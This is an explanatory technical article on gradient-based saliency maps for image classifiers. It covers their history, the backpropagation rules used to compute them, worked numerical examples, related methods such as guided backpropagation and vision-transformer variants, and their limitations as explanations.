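# Gradient-based saliency maps: pixel gradients of a class score as explanations of image classifiers

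## Image classifiers, class scores and the idea of a gradient map

A gradient-based saliency map is made for one image, one class and one image classifier. It has the same height and width as the image, and the brighter a pixel is in the map, the more a small change to that pixel's value in the image would change the classifier's score for the class. People who build or audit classifiers use these maps to examine a single decision, for instance to find out whether a high score for "dog" depends on the animal or on the lawn behind it. The maps are quick to compute and easy to view. It is harder to tell whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model's output depends on and don't merely look sensible to a person, and researchers still disagree about this.

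### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour photograph has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers as input and returns one number for each class on its list.

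Most work on saliency maps studies classifiers that are convolutional networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer turns an array of numbers into a new array. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces one feature map, with high values wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Max-pooling layers shrink the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The chain ends with fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, the bias. The last of these layers has one output per class.

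Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole chain as one nested formula:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W^{m}\,\phi\big(W^{m-1}\,\phi(\dots\phi(W^{1}\mathbf{x}+b^{1})\dots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^{m}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the image written as one long list, $W^{i}$ and $b^{i}$ are the weights and biases of layer $i$, and $\phi$ is the activation function, such as ReLU. Convolutional layers fit the formula because a convolution is a set of weighted sums. Training sets the weights and biases. A saliency map is computed after training, so both stay fixed and only the image varies.

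The number that comes out for class $c$ is the class score, or logit, written $S_c(I)$ for an image $I$. It can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. To get probabilities, classifiers feed all the scores through the softmax function:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. For three classes with scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score drops from 1 to −1 and the other two stay the same, the first class's probability rises to about 0.84, although its own score has not changed. Each class's probability therefore depends on all the scores, not just its own. Anyone explaining "the output for this class" has to choose between the score and the probability, and the standard gradient map uses the score.

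### Nudging a pixel

Raising a single pixel value by a tiny amount, with the rest of the image unchanged, will usually change the score a little. The derivative of the score with respect to that pixel value is the change in score divided by the change in pixel value, as the change in pixel value approaches zero. If an increase of 0.01 in the pixel value raises the score by 0.03, the derivative is about 3. If the score falls, the derivative is negative.

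The gradient is the full list of these derivatives, one for every number in the image, or 150,528 in the example above. It is usually called the input gradient because it is taken with respect to the network's inputs rather than its weights. A gradient map shows the gradient's magnitude and drops the sign, so a pixel can appear bright whether brightening or darkening it would raise the score. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer use of the chain rule that is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one pass, without changing the pixels one at a time.

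A gradient map shows which pixels in a given image would change a class score most if altered slightly. If the classifier were a single weighted sum of pixels, the derivatives would be the weights, and every image would get the same map. In a deep network, the ReLUs pass some signals and block others depending on the image, so the derivatives differ between images. Near any given image, the gradient supplies the weights of a linear approximation to the network.

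In computer vision, the term "saliency map" also has an older, separate meaning. It refers to a prediction of where people will look first in a scene, which researchers check against eye-tracking recordings. A gradient map contains no information about human viewers. Retraining the classifier, or computing the gradient for "cat" instead of "dog", changes the gradient map for the same photograph but doesn't change where people look first. The two can coincide when the classifier depends on whatever catches the eye, but the computation doesn't guarantee this.

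### Where the idea came from

The term "saliency map" was applied to neural networks well before deep learning, though for a different quantity. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) worked with brain scans from positron emission tomography, which measures neural activity indirectly. They trained a small network on 64 scans, eight from each of eight subjects, to predict how frequently the subject was making rapid eye movements. They defined the saliency of an input as the change in the training cost, the network's total error on its training examples, when that input is removed. The most salient points formed a cluster in the visual cortex, in agreement with other analyses of the same data. Each scan had 34,863 active points, so removing each one and retraining was impractical. The group instead used derivatives to estimate the change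 in cost from an expansion around the trained network. The resulting map described the whole model and its training set and did not explain any single scan.

The step to single decisions came with Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which appeared in a journal the year after. Existing methods ranked input features by their usefulness over a whole training set, and the group wanted to know which features mattered for one particular case. For a classifier with two classes and a probability $p(x)$ for the positive one, they defined the explanation of a case $x_0$ as the gradient at that point:

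$$\eta_p(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}$$

Their main application was in chemistry, where local gradients revealed an exception that a single ranking of features for all compounds would have hidden. They trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using a set of 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Across the test compounds, nine out of ten substructures already known to be toxic had positive gradients, as expected. One of the nine was the epoxide group. But for almost all the steroids that contained an epoxide, its gradient was just below zero, which fits what chemists had known since the 1980s: steroids are immune to the epoxide's toxic effect.

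Baehrens and colleagues also tested their method on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten twos and eights. The classifier gave only labels, with no probability to differentiate, so they fitted a smooth approximation that disagreed with it on 2% of the test digits and took the gradient of that. For many of the twos, the gradient highlighted the strokes that would make an eight if added. Moving the image in steps along the gradient turned some twos into eights, but far from all. Baehrens and colleagues also pointed out that the gradient is zero where the probability peaks, even for a feature on which the classification plainly depends, and later methods inherited this weakness.

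In the same year, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used the input gradient differently in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, to see what a unit deep inside a network responds to. Their procedure, which they called activation maximization, starts from an image of random pixel values, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, moves the image a step in that direction and rescales the pixel values to a fixed overall magnitude. It repeats these steps until the activation stops growing. On networks trained with handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because such a non-linear function need not have a single peak. The networks had learned without labels, so they had no class scores to maximize.

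### The 2013 network and its two kinds of picture

In December 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) combined the two lines of work by computing gradients of the class score in a network for full-size photographs. The photographs came from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images. That year's training set held 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

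The network had eight layers with weights. The first convolutional layer had 64 filters and the next four had 256 each. Two fully connected layers with 4,096 outputs each followed, then a last one with 1,000, one per class. On the contest's validation images, its highest-scoring class was wrong 39.7% of the time (top-1 error), and the correct class was missing from its five highest scores 17.7% of the time (top-5 error). These results were slightly better than the 40.7% and 18.2% of the single network it was modelled on, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, whose success in the 2012 contest had revived interest in neural networks. It is a weak classifier by later standards. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, lists a winning top-5 error of 2.25% for 2017. The early gradient maps thus describe a network that was often wrong.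 A map for a wrong prediction can still show what that prediction was sensitive to, but the high error rate is a reason for caution in assuming that maps of newer models look similar.

The image-specific map described above is one of two kinds of picture that Simonyan and colleagues made from the same derivative, and readers easily confuse the two. To make this map, they computed the gradient once for a real photograph and left the photograph unchanged. They acknowledged that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique earlier. They also turned the maps into rough outlines of objects, even though the network had learned only from image labels.

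The other is the class visualisation, which needs no photograph at all. It is Erhan's procedure with a class score in place of a hidden unit, and the aim is to find an image that solves

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$$

The second term penalises large pixel values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The search starts from an image of zeros and follows the gradient upwards, with the network's weights held fixed. Adding the average training image at the end restores the normal range of pixel values. The resulting synthetic image shows several aspects of the class's appearance at once. The group maximised the score rather than the softmax probability because the search could also raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less striking.

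A class visualisation thus produces one picture per class (or several, if the search ends in different places), which reflects what the network has learned to associate with "goose" in general. It doesn't explain why a particular photograph got a high score for "goose". The gradient map concerns only that photograph. Later work has developed the synthetic pictures further. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), for example, introduced additional penalties that made them easier to recognise.

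### Where gradient maps stand today

The gradient map is now one of many attribution methods, which assign importance values to the parts of an input. Wang and colleagues explain that there are so many methods because each input in an image has an unknown importance value, but only one prediction constrains them all, so infinitely many assignments fit. Each method selects an assignment by adding an assumption. The gradient map's assumption is that importance means sensitivity to very small changes, which they call a reasonable starting point.

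The plain gradient map is no longer the most popular choice. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes class activation mapping and its variants as the dominant family of saliency methods. The best known of these, Grad-CAM, also uses derivatives of the class score, but takes them with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer and averages them over each map. This produces a smooth blob instead of a scatter of pixels, but misses small or faint features. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of this family, states that the weakness of its gradient-based methods is that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution. The plain gradient map has the same weakness. *CE-FAM* (2025) notes that saliency maps highlight regions but leave the user to work out what about those regions mattered.

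The plain gradient method is still used, partly as a baseline and partly because it is convenient. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which studies how training affects the quality of explanations, uses the gradient of the predicted class's score as one of its two standard attributions, under the name Vanilla Gradient. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), maps of this sort remain useful for rapid inspection and debugging because anyone with access to a network's weights can produce one with a few backward passes. The same paper cites Adebayo and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that a saliency map can look convincing and still fail to reflect the model's parameters.

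## Computing the map by backpropagation

To compute a gradient map, a program runs the network forwards on the image, selects a class, and backpropagates the gradient of that class's score to the pixels. The forward pass is the same one that classifies the image, except that the program also stores which ReLUs received a positive input and which position held the largest value in each max-pooling neighbourhood, because the backward pass depends on both.

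Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps for the highest-scoring class, but the procedure works for any class. A map for the second-highest-scoring class may help to explain a near miss. The backward pass starts with a 1 at the chosen class score and a 0 at every other score. The 1 is the derivative of the score with respect to itself, and the zeros exclude the other classes. Starting from the softmax probability or the training loss would give a different map.

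The program then works backward from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it uses the derivatives of the chosen score with respect to the layer's outputs to compute the derivatives with respect to its inputs. These derivatives are the backward signal. Following the chain rule, the program multiplies the signal at each output by the derivative of that output with respect to the input, and adds up the products if the input feeds several outputs. The inputs of the first layer are the pixels, so the signal there is the input gradient.

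### The rule for each layer

A fully connected layer computes $z = Wx + b$. Its backward rule is

$$g_x = W^{\top} g_z$$

where $g_z$ is the signal at the outputs and $g_x$ the signal at the inputs. An input that enters an output with weight 3 gets back three times that output's signal. The bias drops out, because a constant doesn't change when the input does.

A convolutional layer also computes weighted sums, but with the same few weights at every position. Take a one-dimensional filter $(a, b, c)$ with outputs $y_i = a x_{i-1} + b x_i + c x_{i+1}$. The input $x_i$ enters three of these outputs: $y_{i-1}$ with weight $c$, $y_i$ with weight $b$ and $y_{i+1}$ with weight $a$. Its signal is therefore

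$$g_{x_i} = c\,g_{y_{i-1}} + b\,g_{y_i} + a\,g_{y_{i+1}}$$

This is again a convolution, with the filter reversed. For images, this means flipping the filter both vertically and horizontally; *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) includes a derivation. If the layer has many filters, their results are summed.

A ReLU passes the signal unchanged where its forward input was positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere:

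$$g_{\text{in}} = g_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{1}(x > 0)$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, and the formula uses 0 there. The condition depends only on the forward input $x$, so when it holds, a negative signal passes through the ReLU just as a positive one does.

Max-pooling sends the whole signal back to the position that held the maximum. Suppose a neighbourhood contains the values 3, 7, 1 and 4, so its output is 7, and a signal of 5 arrives at that output. A tiny change to any value except the 7 wouldn't alter the output, so the signals at the four inputs are 0, 5, 0 and 0. Where neighbourhoods overlap, one value can be the maximum in several of them, and it receives the sum of their signals.

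In training, the backward pass uses the same rules but starts from the loss, which measures the error on a labelled image, and finds the derivatives with respect to the weights. For a weight in a fully connected layer, this derivative is the signal at the weight's output times the forward value at its input. An optimiser then changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss, while the image stays fixed. For a gradient map, the program needs no label and skips the weight derivatives, but it carries the signal one step further than training requires, through the first layer to the pixels.

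### A network with four pixels

The rules are easy to follow by hand on a greyscale image of four pixels, $x = (1, 2, 0, 1)$, and a network with two hidden units and one class score:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$$

$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_3 + 2x_4 - 2)$$

$$S = 2h_1 + 3h_2$$

In the forward pass, the first ReLU receives 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 and outputs 3. The second receives −1 + 0 + 2 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0. The score is 2 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 6.

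The backward pass starts with a gradient of 1 at $S$. Multiplying it by the weights 2 and 3 gives 2 at $h_1$ and 3 at $h_2$. The first ReLU had a positive input, so the 2 passes through unchanged. The second had a negative input, so the 3 becomes 0 and that unit adds nothing to the pixel gradients. The first unit's weights on the four pixels are 1, 1, −1 and 0, and multiplying them by 2 gives the gradient (2, 2, −2, 0). The gradient map takes absolute values, so it is (2, 2, 2, 0).

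Changing the pixels confirms the result. Raising the first pixel from 1 to 1.01 raises $h_1$ to 3.01 and the score from 6 to 6.02, twice the change in the pixel. Raising the fourth pixel to 1.01 moves the second ReLU's input only from −1 to −0.98, so the score stays at 6. The fourth pixel is black in the map even though it has the largest weight of any pixel, because the only unit that uses it is off for this image. If the fourth pixel were 2, that unit would be on, and the gradient would be (−1, 2, 1, 6).

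### From gradient to picture

The numbers in the input gradient can be positive or negative and of any size, but a greyscale picture needs one value per pixel between black and white. Converting the gradient into a picture takes several choices, and each one hides some of the information in the gradient.

Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign by taking the absolute value. In the four-pixel example, this hides that brightening the third pixel lowers the score, while brightening either of the first two raises it. A signed map, with red for positive and blue for negative, would keep this information but is easy to misread. The sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, not whether the pixel counts for or against the class. If a network responds to a dark beak against a bright sky, the beak is evidence for the bird, but its pixels may well have negative derivatives because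 darkening them would increase the contrast.

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest magnitude:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |g_{ijk}|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column and $k$ is the colour channel. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) instead adds up the three magnitudes. The two rules can rank pixels differently. For pixels with derivatives (0.9, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the maximum ranks the first higher, 0.9 to 0.5, while the sum ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 0.9. Neither rule shows which colour the score depends on. Adding the derivatives with their signs gives the response to brightening all three channels equally, but it misses sensitivity to hue. A pixel with derivatives (0.5, −0.5, 0) gets a value of zero, although a shift from green to red would raise the score.

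Displaying the map then requires a brightness scale. Dividing every value by the largest one fits the values into the range from 0 to 1 but erases their overall magnitude. A map whose largest derivative is 0.001 then looks as bright as one whose largest is 10, so readers can't compare brightness between images, classes or networks. According to *SmoothGrad* (2017), a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average, which can distort the colour scale and leave the rest of the picture nearly black. The paper proposes capping the values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then appear fully white, and the differences among these most sensitive pixels disappear.

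Some methods also multiply the gradient by the pixel values. In the example this gives (2, 4, 0, 0). The products sum to the score, 6, here because the only active unit has no bias, so each product can look like its pixel's contribution to the score. But the third product is 0 because the pixel's value is 0, although its derivative is −2. *SmoothGrad* warns about this, and also that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none, so part of the sharpness of such maps comes from the photograph.

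Simonyan and colleagues also averaged each of their published maps over ten cropped and reflected sub-images, just as classifiers of the time often averaged their predictions over ten versions of an image. A typical set, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in training and describe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, consists of 224-by-224-pixel crops from the four corners and centre of a 256-by-256 image, each with and without a horizontal flip. With such a set, a pixel in the extreme corner of the photograph lies in only two of the ten crops, while a central pixel lies in all of them. Averaging also hides disagreement between the crops, because a region that is bright in one map and dark in nine looks the same as a region that is faint in all ten. A map computed in a single pass should look rougher than the 2013 maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

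### The procedure in code, and its cost

Without the ten crops, the whole procedure takes a few lines:

```
scores = forward(network, image)     # keep ReLU signs and max positions
c = chosen class, or index of the largest score
g = zeros(number of classes)
g[c] = 1
for layer in reversed(network.layers):
    g = layer.backward(g)            # weights stay fixed
M[i, j] = max over channels k of abs(g[i, j, k])
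cap = 99th percentile of M
map = minimum(M, cap) / cap          # assumes cap > 0
```

In practice, deep-learning libraries supply the loop, and the user only has to request derivatives with respect to the image.

Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has, because the gradients for all the pixels share intermediate results. Estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time would require an extra forward pass for every value in the image.

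In Katakam's timings on a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, a plain gradient map took about 11 milliseconds per image. Two methods that each average 50 gradients took about 104 and 132 milliseconds. These figures are rough, because the same comparison lists about 20 milliseconds for a variant that Katakam describes as equivalent to the plain gradient.

### Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation

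Two well-known methods differ from the plain gradient mainly in what they do at a ReLU. The older is the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus applied to trained classifiers a month before Simonyan and colleagues published their maps. To see which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation, they ran a forward pass, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and sent the remaining one back towards the pixels. At each layer, the deconvnet puts values back at the recorded positions of the maxima (which they called switches), applies a ReLU, and convolves the result with the flipped filters.

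Zeiler and Fergus described the deconvnet's steps as an approximate inversion of the network and did not derive them from the gradient. They applied a ReLU to the backward signal because feature maps are never negative in the forward pass, so a valid reconstruction shouldn't be either. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that the steps for convolution and max-pooling match the gradient's exactly and that only the ReLU step differs. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's forward input was negative, while the deconvnet ignores the forward input and blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative.

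Zeiler and Fergus used deconvnet pictures to interpret a network's features and improve its design. They found that one feature map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, although the image patches that activated it seemed to have little in common. Pictures of the first two layers of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network revealed filters that captured little medium-scale detail, as well as artefacts from the large steps between filter positions. Smaller filters and shorter steps fixed both problems and improved classification.

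In the four-pixel example, the signals at the two hidden units are 2 and 3. Both are positive, so the deconvnet rule passes both, including the one at the unit that is off. The result is 2 × (1, 1, −1, 0) + 3 × (−1, 0, 1, 2) = (−1, 2, 1, 6). The largest value is at the fourth pixel, although the score is insensitive to that pixel. The example also has no max-pooling, so this backward pass would give the same four numbers for every image.

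Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) ran into this problem in *Striving for Simplicity*. They had replaced all max-pooling in an ImageNet classifier with convolutions that move in larger steps, and its top-1 error of 41.2% was still close to that of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network. But without max-pooling there were no switches, and the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. They explained that higher layers respond to many variants of a pattern, so no single picture can represent them all, and a reconstruction needs information from a particular image.

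Their solution, guided backpropagation, combines the two conditions. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016), which applies the method to a model that answers questions about images, states the rule in compact form:

$$g_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}(x > 0)\cdot\mathbf{1}(g_{\text{out}} > 0)\cdot g_{\text{out}}$$

Guided backpropagation passes the signal only if the forward input and the backward signal are both positive. In the four-pixel example, it gives (2, 2, −2, 0), the same as the plain gradient, because both backward signals are positive and the second condition blocks nothing. The two methods differ if the weight on $h_1$ is −2 instead of 2, which makes the score −6. The signal at $h_1$ is then −2, and guided backpropagation blocks it.

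| Backward rule | Signal passes a ReLU if | Result for $S = 2h_1 + 3h_2$ | Result for $S = -2h_1 + 3h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | forward input is positive | (2, 2, −2, 0) | (−2, −2, 2, 0) |
| Deconvnet | backward signal is positive | (−1, 2, 1, 6) | (−3, 0, 3, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (2, 2, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

In the last column, guided backpropagation gives an empty map even though the score changes by 2 for each unit change in any of the first three pixels. Wang and colleagues call this inability to identify negative influence a clear drawback of both altered rules. Springenberg and colleagues noted that neither rule computes a true gradient.

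The appeal of guided backpropagation was how its images looked. To compare the three rules, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their trained network, which gave the deconvnet the switches it needs. Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest images, and it did equally well without switches. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner images. They judged the results by eye, on a small number of images.

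Much of that cleanness follows from the rule. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of guided backpropagation to explain a network that predicts a photograph's correct orientation. In its map, a pixel stands out only if at least one path connects it to the output through active ReLUs with a positive derivative at every step, so far more pixels are exactly zero than in the plain gradient. In *Robust Explainability* (2021), Nielsen, Dera and colleagues write that removing negative contributions may reduce noise in some cases. But a rule that discards part of the signal tends to give tidier pictures whether or not that part mattered to the score. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when the network's higher layers have random weights.

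### Vision transformers

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches instead of applying a hierarchy of convolutions. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear layer converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The standard design adds one extra token, the class token, from which the last layer computes the class scores. In between, attention layers compute each token's new value as a weighted average over all the tokens, using a softmax to compute the weights from the tokens themselves.

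The gradient map is defined the same way for transformers as for convolutional networks, and Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for both in *Does Explainability Transfer?* This is an advantage over Grad-CAM, which needs feature maps laid out like the image. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) explains that attention doesn't inherently produce such maps, and lists several places inside a transformer from which people have taken substitutes. A gradient map doesn't require choosing among these places, because the backward pass always ends at the pixels.

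The backward rules do change. In a ReLU network, each gate is either open or shut, and a tiny change to the image normally leaves it as it is. Attention weights shift with every change to the image, however small. A single number shows the consequence. If a layer multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, $f(x) = a(x)\,x$, the product rule gives

$$f'(x) = a(x) + a'(x)\,x$$

The first term is the response with the factor held fixed, and the second comes from the change in the factor. For a ReLU, $a$ is 0 or 1, so the second term is zero except at the switching point, but for attention it is generally nonzero. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for whole transformer layers and argues that the second term can amplify unstable, fine-grained components of the gradient. Its method drops that term and averages what remains over slightly shifted,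 rotated and noisy copies of the image. The paper reports more stable and precise maps. Without the second term, however, the result is no longer the derivative of the score, a drawback similar to that of guided backpropagation.

The altered ReLU rules also lose their basis in vision transformers, which mostly use a different activation function, the GELU. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes the GELU as a smoother variant of the ReLU. It has no hard switch between on and off. At an input of −1, the value that reached the second unit in the four-pixel example, a ReLU has a derivative of 0 and a GELU about −0.08. Replacing both ReLUs in that example with GELUs would make the gradient about (2.27, 2.02, −2.27, −0.50), so the fourth pixel would no longer be black. Convolutional networks can use GELUs too. The same paper reports that one kept its accuracy of 80.6% when GELUs replaced its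 ReLUs.

All patches pass through the same linear layer, so the backward pass uses the same weights to spread each token's signal over the pixels of its patch. Wróbel and colleagues attribute grid-like artefacts in pixel-level maps to this layer and to attention. Some transformers, such as the Swin Transformer, restrict attention to local windows, and Nishankar and colleagues note that the limited exchange between windows can leave artefacts along the window borders. A bright line in such a map may therefore follow the network's grid rather than anything in the photograph.

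Computing the map still takes a single backward pass. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) names this as the main strength of gradient methods on vision transformers, and the instability of raw gradients in deep transformers as their main weakness. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. Most of the evidence about gradient maps comes from convolutional networks, so anyone who wants to rely on these maps for a transformer needs to test them on that transformer.

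## What a pixel gradient says about changing the image

Simonyan and colleagues justified their maps using a much simpler model than a deep network, a classifier whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels.

$$S = w \cdot I + b$$

Raising pixel $i$ by $d$ changes this score by $w_i d$. This holds for any $d$, however bright the pixel already is and whatever values the other pixels have. Each weight is therefore the sensitivity of the score to its pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues took the weight's magnitude as the pixel's importance.

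For a deep network, the linear approximation near a given image $I_0$ is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + g \cdot (I - I_0), \qquad g = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The input gradient $g$ takes the place of $w$. For a smooth network, the expansion leaves out terms containing squares and products of pixel changes. Making the changes ten times smaller makes these terms at least a hundred times smaller, so they are negligible for small enough changes. In a network made only of weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling, the approximation is exact until a ReLU switches or a maximum moves to a different position. In the four-pixel example, the score near the image (1, 2, 0, 1) is exactly $2(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ while the first hidden unit stays on and the second stays off.

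This argument supports only the claim that a gradient map ranks pixels by the effect of an infinitesimal change to one pixel at a time. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines saliency maps in nearly these words. Simonyan and colleagues describe the highest-ranked pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. Both descriptions assume small changes and depend on the units of the pixel values. If a program divides the red values by a larger constant than the blue ones before they enter the network, derivatives with respect to the rescaled values can rank the pixels differently than derivatives with respect to the original values would.

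Birchfield describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at", and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. Neither claim follows from the Taylor expansion. The second may often be true, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### Larger changes and saturated scores

The second hidden unit in the four-pixel example is $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_3 + 2x_4 - 2)$. It is off for the image (1, 2, 0, 1), so the fourth pixel has a gradient of zero. Raising that pixel from 1 to 1.5 does not change the score. Above 1.5 the unit is on, and each further increase of 0.1 adds 0.6 to the score. At 2, the score has risen from 6 to 9. The first pixel is bright in the map, but doubling it instead raises the score only to 8.

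The error can also go the other way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then saturates, meaning that it stays flat. At $x = 0.9$ the derivative is 1, but raising $x$ by 1 increases the output by only 0.1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ were 0.

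With two inputs, saturation can also defeat the obvious alternative of removing inputs one by one. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network that computes

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

At (1, 1) the ReLU's input is −1, so $y$ is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). Setting either input to zero leaves $y$ at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. A classifier could behave this way on a photograph if either of two features, say a dog's muzzle or its ears, were enough for a high score. The map would then be dark on both, and covering either one would change the score little. The score in a large network is probably rarely completely flat, but the derivatives can be small for the same reason.

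Inputs can also affect the output by switching a unit off. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes another small network, in which two inputs of −1 switch off a unit, lowering the output from 0.5 to 0.1. The derivatives with respect to both inputs are zero because the gradient can't pass backward through the inactive unit.

### Changing several pixels together

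Whether the score for "dog" depends on the lawn is a question about thousands of pixels. For infinitesimal changes, the effects of separate pixels add up, so the gradient gives their joint effect, but for larger changes it generally doesn't. In the four-pixel image, raising the third pixel by 0.5 lowers the score by 1, and raising the fourth by 0.5 has no effect. Together, the two changes switch on the second unit, so the score rises by 0.5 instead of falling by 1.

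The extreme case is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. It can be extended to real inputs as $f(a, b) = a + b - 2ab$. At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), which suggests that raising both inputs to 1 would raise the output by 2, but the output stays at 0.

Katakam trained a network with 234 parameters on images of 8 by 8 pixels, in which the class was an XOR of pixel values in four-pixel shapes. None of the tested methods produced a map that scored above 0.01 for overlap with the shape. Katakam attributes this to gradients cancelling on average over many images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the derivative with respect to $a$ is $1 - 2b$, which is 1 or −1, and a map that drops the sign keeps its full magnitude. The plain gradient did better on another measure, with its brightest pixel falling on the shape in about 21% of the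 images, compared with 5% for random maps. The experiment is small, but it fits the idea that a gradient map may indicate where the relevant pixels are without showing how they combine.

No better formula can fully remove this limit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) defines a property called Sensitivity-n, which a method has if the attributions of every set of $n$ inputs add up to the drop in the score when all $n$ are set to zero. The saturated network above shows why no method can have this property for every $n$. Removing either input alone leaves the score unchanged, so both attributions would have to be 0, yet they would also have to sum to 1 because removing both inputs lowers the score by 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods they studied, the property holds for all $n$ only if the model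 behaves linearly. They also covered parts of a photograph with grey patches and found that the map centred on the main subject only when the patches were large.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Even where the gradient is exact, it may be the wrong quantity. Ancona and colleagues imagine a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

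Someone deciding where to put another dollar should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the person has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the resulting $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses the ranking by derivative, even though the model is linear and nothing saturates.

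The derivatives, like a gradient map, measure sensitivity, while the dollar amounts measure contribution. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, though other writers use those terms for explanations of single predictions and of whole models. They think people usually want an explanation to show contribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) draws the same distinction and recommends comparing methods only within each kind.

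In the investment example, each contribution is the derivative times the amount invested. For an image, the same product is called gradient times input, $x_i g_i$. Shrikumar and colleagues described it in 2016 as a first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate extends the slope at the actual image all the way to black, so it is inaccurate when the slope changes along the way. In the saturated network it gives 1 × 0 = 0 for both inputs, which is no better than the plain gradient.

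Gradient times input can also jump when the output barely changes. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0 for any input up to 10, and almost 0 for an input just above 10. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that gradient times input assigns 0 to an input just below 10, but a little over 10 to an input just above it, offset by −10 for the bias.

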